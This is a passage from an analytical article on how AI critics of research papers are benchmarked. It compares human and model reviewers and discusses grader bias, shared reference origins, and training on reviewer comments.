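The AI reviewers thus seem to find good objections more often than weak ones, and merely copying reviewers' habits would not explain this difference. The confidence intervals for 36.3% and 26.9% overlap, so the difference could be smaller, but it is still a good reason to build references from objections that experts have approved.

Other results from the same study show how much recall can differ from quality. The scientists judged GPT-5.2's review to be at least as good as the top-rated human's on 48.6% of papers, compared with 30–32% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Yet GPT-5.2 had the lowest recall of the three on PeerReview Bench. It made slightly fewer objections, but its recall per objection was also the lowest.

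### The leave-one-out human baseline

One way to measure human performance is to grade a human critique as if it came from a model. For each of 1,300 papers, Deng and colleagues picked one human review at random and scored it against the paper's other reviews. They scored the AI critics against those same remaining reviews.

A fair comparison grades human and AI critics against the same references. If reviewers worked independently, a human reviewer's objection would have about a 45% chance of matching something in two other reviews and a 59% chance with three. An AI critic graded against three reviews would then look more precise than an equally good human graded against two.

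The table shows average scores out of 5 from the GPT-5-Mini grader. "Correctness" here means agreement with the human objections.

| Critic | Correctness | Thoroughness | Grounding | Verifiability | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 3.55 | 2.37 | 3.75 | 2.38 | 4.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.91 | 3.01 | 4.67 | 3.16 | 4.47 |
| Average of 18 models | 3.46 | 2.41 | 3.71 | 2.19 | 4.35 |

A thoroughness score of 2.41 out of 5 is slightly above what a human reviewer gets, although it seems poor without the human row for comparison. On correctness, only five of the 18 models beat the human baseline, and GPT-5.2 had the largest lead, at 0.36.

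A model can agree with human reviewers more than they agree with one another just by raising typical objections. Suppose three reviewers each raise the same two objections and two more that no one else raises. Graded against any one colleague, each reviewer has two matches and an F1 of 4/8, or 0.50. A model that raises only the two shared objections has found nothing the reviewers missed. But it also has two matches, and because it raises fewer objections, its F1 is 4/6, or 0.67.

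GPT-5.2's reviews were broad, so it probably didn't get its lead by sticking to the two or three most common points. But the example shows why a score above the baseline is not enough to call a critic better than a human reviewer. The baseline also represents a randomly chosen reviewer, not the best one available. In Kim and colleagues' study, 48.2% of the top-rated reviewers' objections got full marks, compared with 36.2% of the lowest-rated reviewers' objections.

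### Using wrong objections as the reference

Critics should agree less with a reference that is wrong. Deng and colleagues could test this because they had already sorted the objections in their benchmark into those that seemed valid and those that seemed wrong after the authors' replies and the meta-review. They scored the same critics for correctness against each set, leaving out objections about figures and tables.

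| Critic | Valid objections as reference | Wrong objections as reference | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 3.55 | 3.08 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.89 | 3.80 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 3.83 | 3.56 | 0.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.70 | 3.22 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.56 | 3.17 | 0.39 |
| Average of 18 models | 3.46 | 3.10 | 0.36 |

Human reviewers and Gemini 3 Pro agreed much less with the wrong objections than with the valid ones, as we'd expect if the score partly reflects ability. GPT-5.2 agreed with the wrong objections almost as much as with the valid ones, so its lead over human reviewers was twice as large on the wrong objections.

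Deng and colleagues see a risk that some AI critics repeat the kinds of mistakes that human reviewers make. The unreliable labels are another possible explanation. The model that settled disputes with authors was right only about two thirds of the time, and many of the "wrong" objections may be valid. But label errors should have reduced the drop for every critic, and they don't explain why Gemini 3 Pro's drop was five times as large as GPT-5.2's.

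GPT-5.2's breadth may be a better explanation. A long review that touches on most topics will overlap with almost any objection, right or wrong, and a lenient grader may give credit for that overlap. If so, a high correctness score for GPT-5.2 partly means that it wrote a lot about the right topics.

The human drop may also be slightly too large. Some objections count as wrong because they were contradicted by another reviewer, sometimes the one whose review is being graded, and no AI critic took part in those disputes.

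A cleaner test would take a reference whose objections are all known to be valid, add one known to be false, and have the grader score the same critiques again. Critics that never made the false objection should keep their scores, and any drop would show how far the grader relies on the reference over the work being critiqued. GPT-4 has made a similar mistake, following a wrong reference answer in AlignBench even though it could give the right one.

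### When one model has several roles

GPT-4-turbo drafted CriticEval's references, graded the critiques and came first as a critic. This overlap could inflate its score. A draft determines which faults the reference mentions, in what order and in how much detail, and annotators who revise it will leave many of those choices in place. As a critic, GPT-4-turbo is likely to make similar choices, and as the grader it may favor them.

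A comparison with GLM-4, the runner-up, gives some reason for suspicion. Lan and colleagues report some scores that depend on a critique's text and some that don't.

| What the model does | Measure | GPT-4-turbo | GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiques one answer | Text score | 7.84 | 7.49 |
| Critiques one answer | Correlation of its ratings with human ratings | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Compares two answers | Text score | 7.89 | 6.80 |
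| Compares two answers | Share of pairs where it picks the better answer | 57.3% | 58.0% |
| Corrects an answer | Text score | 7.69 | 8.10 |
| Corrects an answer | Share of maths and programming answers it gets right | 69.7% | 60.7% |

When critiquing or comparing answers, GPT-4 had the highest text score but did slightly worse than GLM-4 on the measure that ignores the text. On comparisons, its text score was more than a point higher than GLM-4's, although GLM-4 picked the better answer about as often. A shared origin would produce this pattern. But GPT-4 may simply have been better at explaining its choice, which is a different skill from choosing correctly.

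The results for corrections go against the suspicion. GPT-4 drafted those references too, but GLM-4 got the higher text score. Annotators revised the corrections about twice as heavily as the critiques of single answers, which may have removed most of GPT-4's advantage. GPT-4 may also never have had much of an advantage.

Newer benchmarks also use related models in several roles. In PaperSound-23K, GPT-5.4 chose the references and graded the critics. Ryu and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 split the human reviews into objections and identify each paper's main claims.

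### Why AI critics resemble one another

The concern about shared origin also applies when a model is graded against another model's drafts, because different AI critics often raise the same objections. Kim and colleagues compared every objection in one review with every objection in another, and found that 20.9% of the pairs from two AI reviewers made the same criticism, compared with 3.4% of the pairs from two human reviewers.

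This sixfold difference exaggerates the gap, since it depends on the length of the reviews. Two identical lists of four objections have four matches among 16 pairs, or 25%. Two identical lists of nine have nine matches among 81 pairs, or 11%. AI reviews contained 4.2 objections on average and human reviews contained 8.8. Multiplying each rate by the length of the other review gives the average number of counterparts per objection:

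- AI objection, in another AI review: 0.209 × 4.2 = 0.88
- human objection, in another human review: 0.034 × 8.8 = 0.30

Measured this way, AI reviewers still overlap with each other about three times as much as human reviewers do, so an AI-written reference will tend to favour AI critics, including those from other companies.

The overlap could have innocent causes. The three AI reviewers had the same instructions, tools and files, and each could make at most five objections, so they may all have picked the paper's most serious faults. Journal editors, by contrast, often choose human reviewers for their differing expertise. If several good critics independently find the same serious fault, their agreement is a sign of ability.

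The overlap with human reviews partly supports this explanation. An AI objection had about 0.051 × 8.8, or 0.45, counterparts in a given human review, compared with 0.30 for a human objection. This suggests that AI reviewers favour problems that people also notice. But an AI objection had twice as many counterparts in another AI review as in a human one, even though the AI review was half as long. Obvious faults alone probably don't explain this, so the models seem to share some preferences that human reviewers don't have.

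None of this proves that a grader is biased. PeerReview Bench avoids much of the problem by using only human objections as references.

### Swapping the grader or the annotators

Changing the grader can show whether a critic's lead depends on the original grader. PaperCritic stayed first when Ryu and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4 with a Gemini model, and it lost far less recall than Claude Opus 5 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash. If GPT-5.4's grading had favoured PaperCritic, the switch should have reduced its lead. But the references stayed the same, so part of the lead could still come from PaperCritic having learned which objections GPT-5.4 rates as good.

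To test the origin of the references, a benchmark could have two models draft separate sets for the same work. Suppose GPT-4 scores 7.8 and a rival scores 7.5 against references that GPT-4 drafted. Against references that a third model drafted, GPT-4 scores 7.4 and the rival scores 7.6. The effect of the references' origin on GPT-4's lead is the difference between the two gaps:

(7.8 − 7.5) − (7.4 − 7.6) = 0.5

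Here the rival is the better critic when scored against the more neutral references, and GPT-4's apparent lead comes entirely from the references it drafted. MM-CRITIC replaced GPT-4o's references with Gemini's, and the ranking of the critics stayed the same. That is reassuring about the choice of model, but both sets of references came from AI.

The same method works with human annotators. CoCoReviewBench has at least three reviews per paper, so researchers could grade every critic against one reviewer at a time and see how much the ranking changes. Its 14,100 reviews come from many people, so one reviewer's quirks should largely cancel out across the benchmark, but the habits machine-learning reviewers share won't. To find those, researchers would have to use reviews from a different group, such as statisticians reviewing the same papers.

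CriticEval is more exposed to the quirks of a single writer because GPT-4 drafted all of its reference critiques. If GPT-4 tends to end its critiques with suggestions for improvement, many of the references will too, and critic models that don't will lose marks across many tasks.

### Training on what reviewers write

If agreement with reviewers were enough for a high score, training a critic on reviewers' comments should raise its score a lot. Deng and colleagues trained a small model, apparently Qwen3-8B, on human comments on 34,000 conference papers outside their benchmark. The resulting system, ReviewAgent, writes a separate comment on each of 22 topics and then joins the comments.

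ReviewAgent's average score was 0.58 above the human baseline, and GPT-5.2's was 0.59 above it. Qwen3-8B without ReviewAgent's training scored 0.29 below the baseline. It would be surprising if a model that small were really as good a reviewer as GPT-5.2. Much of the gain probably comes from the 22 separate comments, because a version that learned from whole reviews scored only 0.21 above the baseline. A critic could reach the top of this benchmark by covering every topic in the way reviewers usually do.

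ReviewAgent was tested on papers from the same conferences that supplied its training data. Ryu and colleagues gave PaperCritic a harder test. They trained it only on ICLR papers, then tried it on *Nature*-family papers, code, legal contracts and short stories, and the training improved results on all four. A critic that had only learned the tastes of machine-learning reviewers should have gained little on legal contracts, so this is some of the better evidence that training against references can build a general skill. However, GPT-5.4 graded these tests too, and part of the gain may come from learning something simple, such as being more specific.

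### Agreement as part of the aim

A benchmark should reward some agreement with experts. Even when the work shows that an objection is true, whether it matters depends partly on the norms of the field. The objection about missing detail in the CERN analysis, for example, was true but irrelevant by the standards of particle physics. Kim and colleagues list a weak grasp of a subfield's conventions as one of the three main causes of AI reviewers' incorrect objections. Learning those conventions from references therefore makes a model a better critic.

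References also show what reviewers in a field care about. In the conference reviews that Deng and colleagues studied, a paper's overall score had a correlation of 0.44 with the reviewer's opinion of the method's originality, 0.43 with their opinion of the experiments, 0.24 with their opinion of the figures and tables, and 0.15 with their opinion of the ethics. Authors who want to know what could get their paper rejected need a critic whose priorities are roughly the same as the reviewers'.

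Ryu and colleagues try to reduce the role of taste by asking only whether a paper's evidence supports its claims. They leave out how interesting or clear the paper is, which they consider more subjective. But their definition lets a sound objection rest on knowledge in the field, so deciding whether an objection is sound still depends on expert judgement.

This defence works only for norms that experts share. The scientists who rated the same objections often disagreed about how significant they were, so a critic that agrees with one of them is partly agreeing with a personal opinion. A benchmark could give more weight to objections that several experts independently raise or endorse. For example, an objection that two of three experts consider important might count twice as much as one that only one supports.

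Shared norms can also be bad. For example, conference reviewers rarely mention statistical rigour. A critic that learned to ignore missing confidence intervals would follow that norm but fail to tell authors about the problem.
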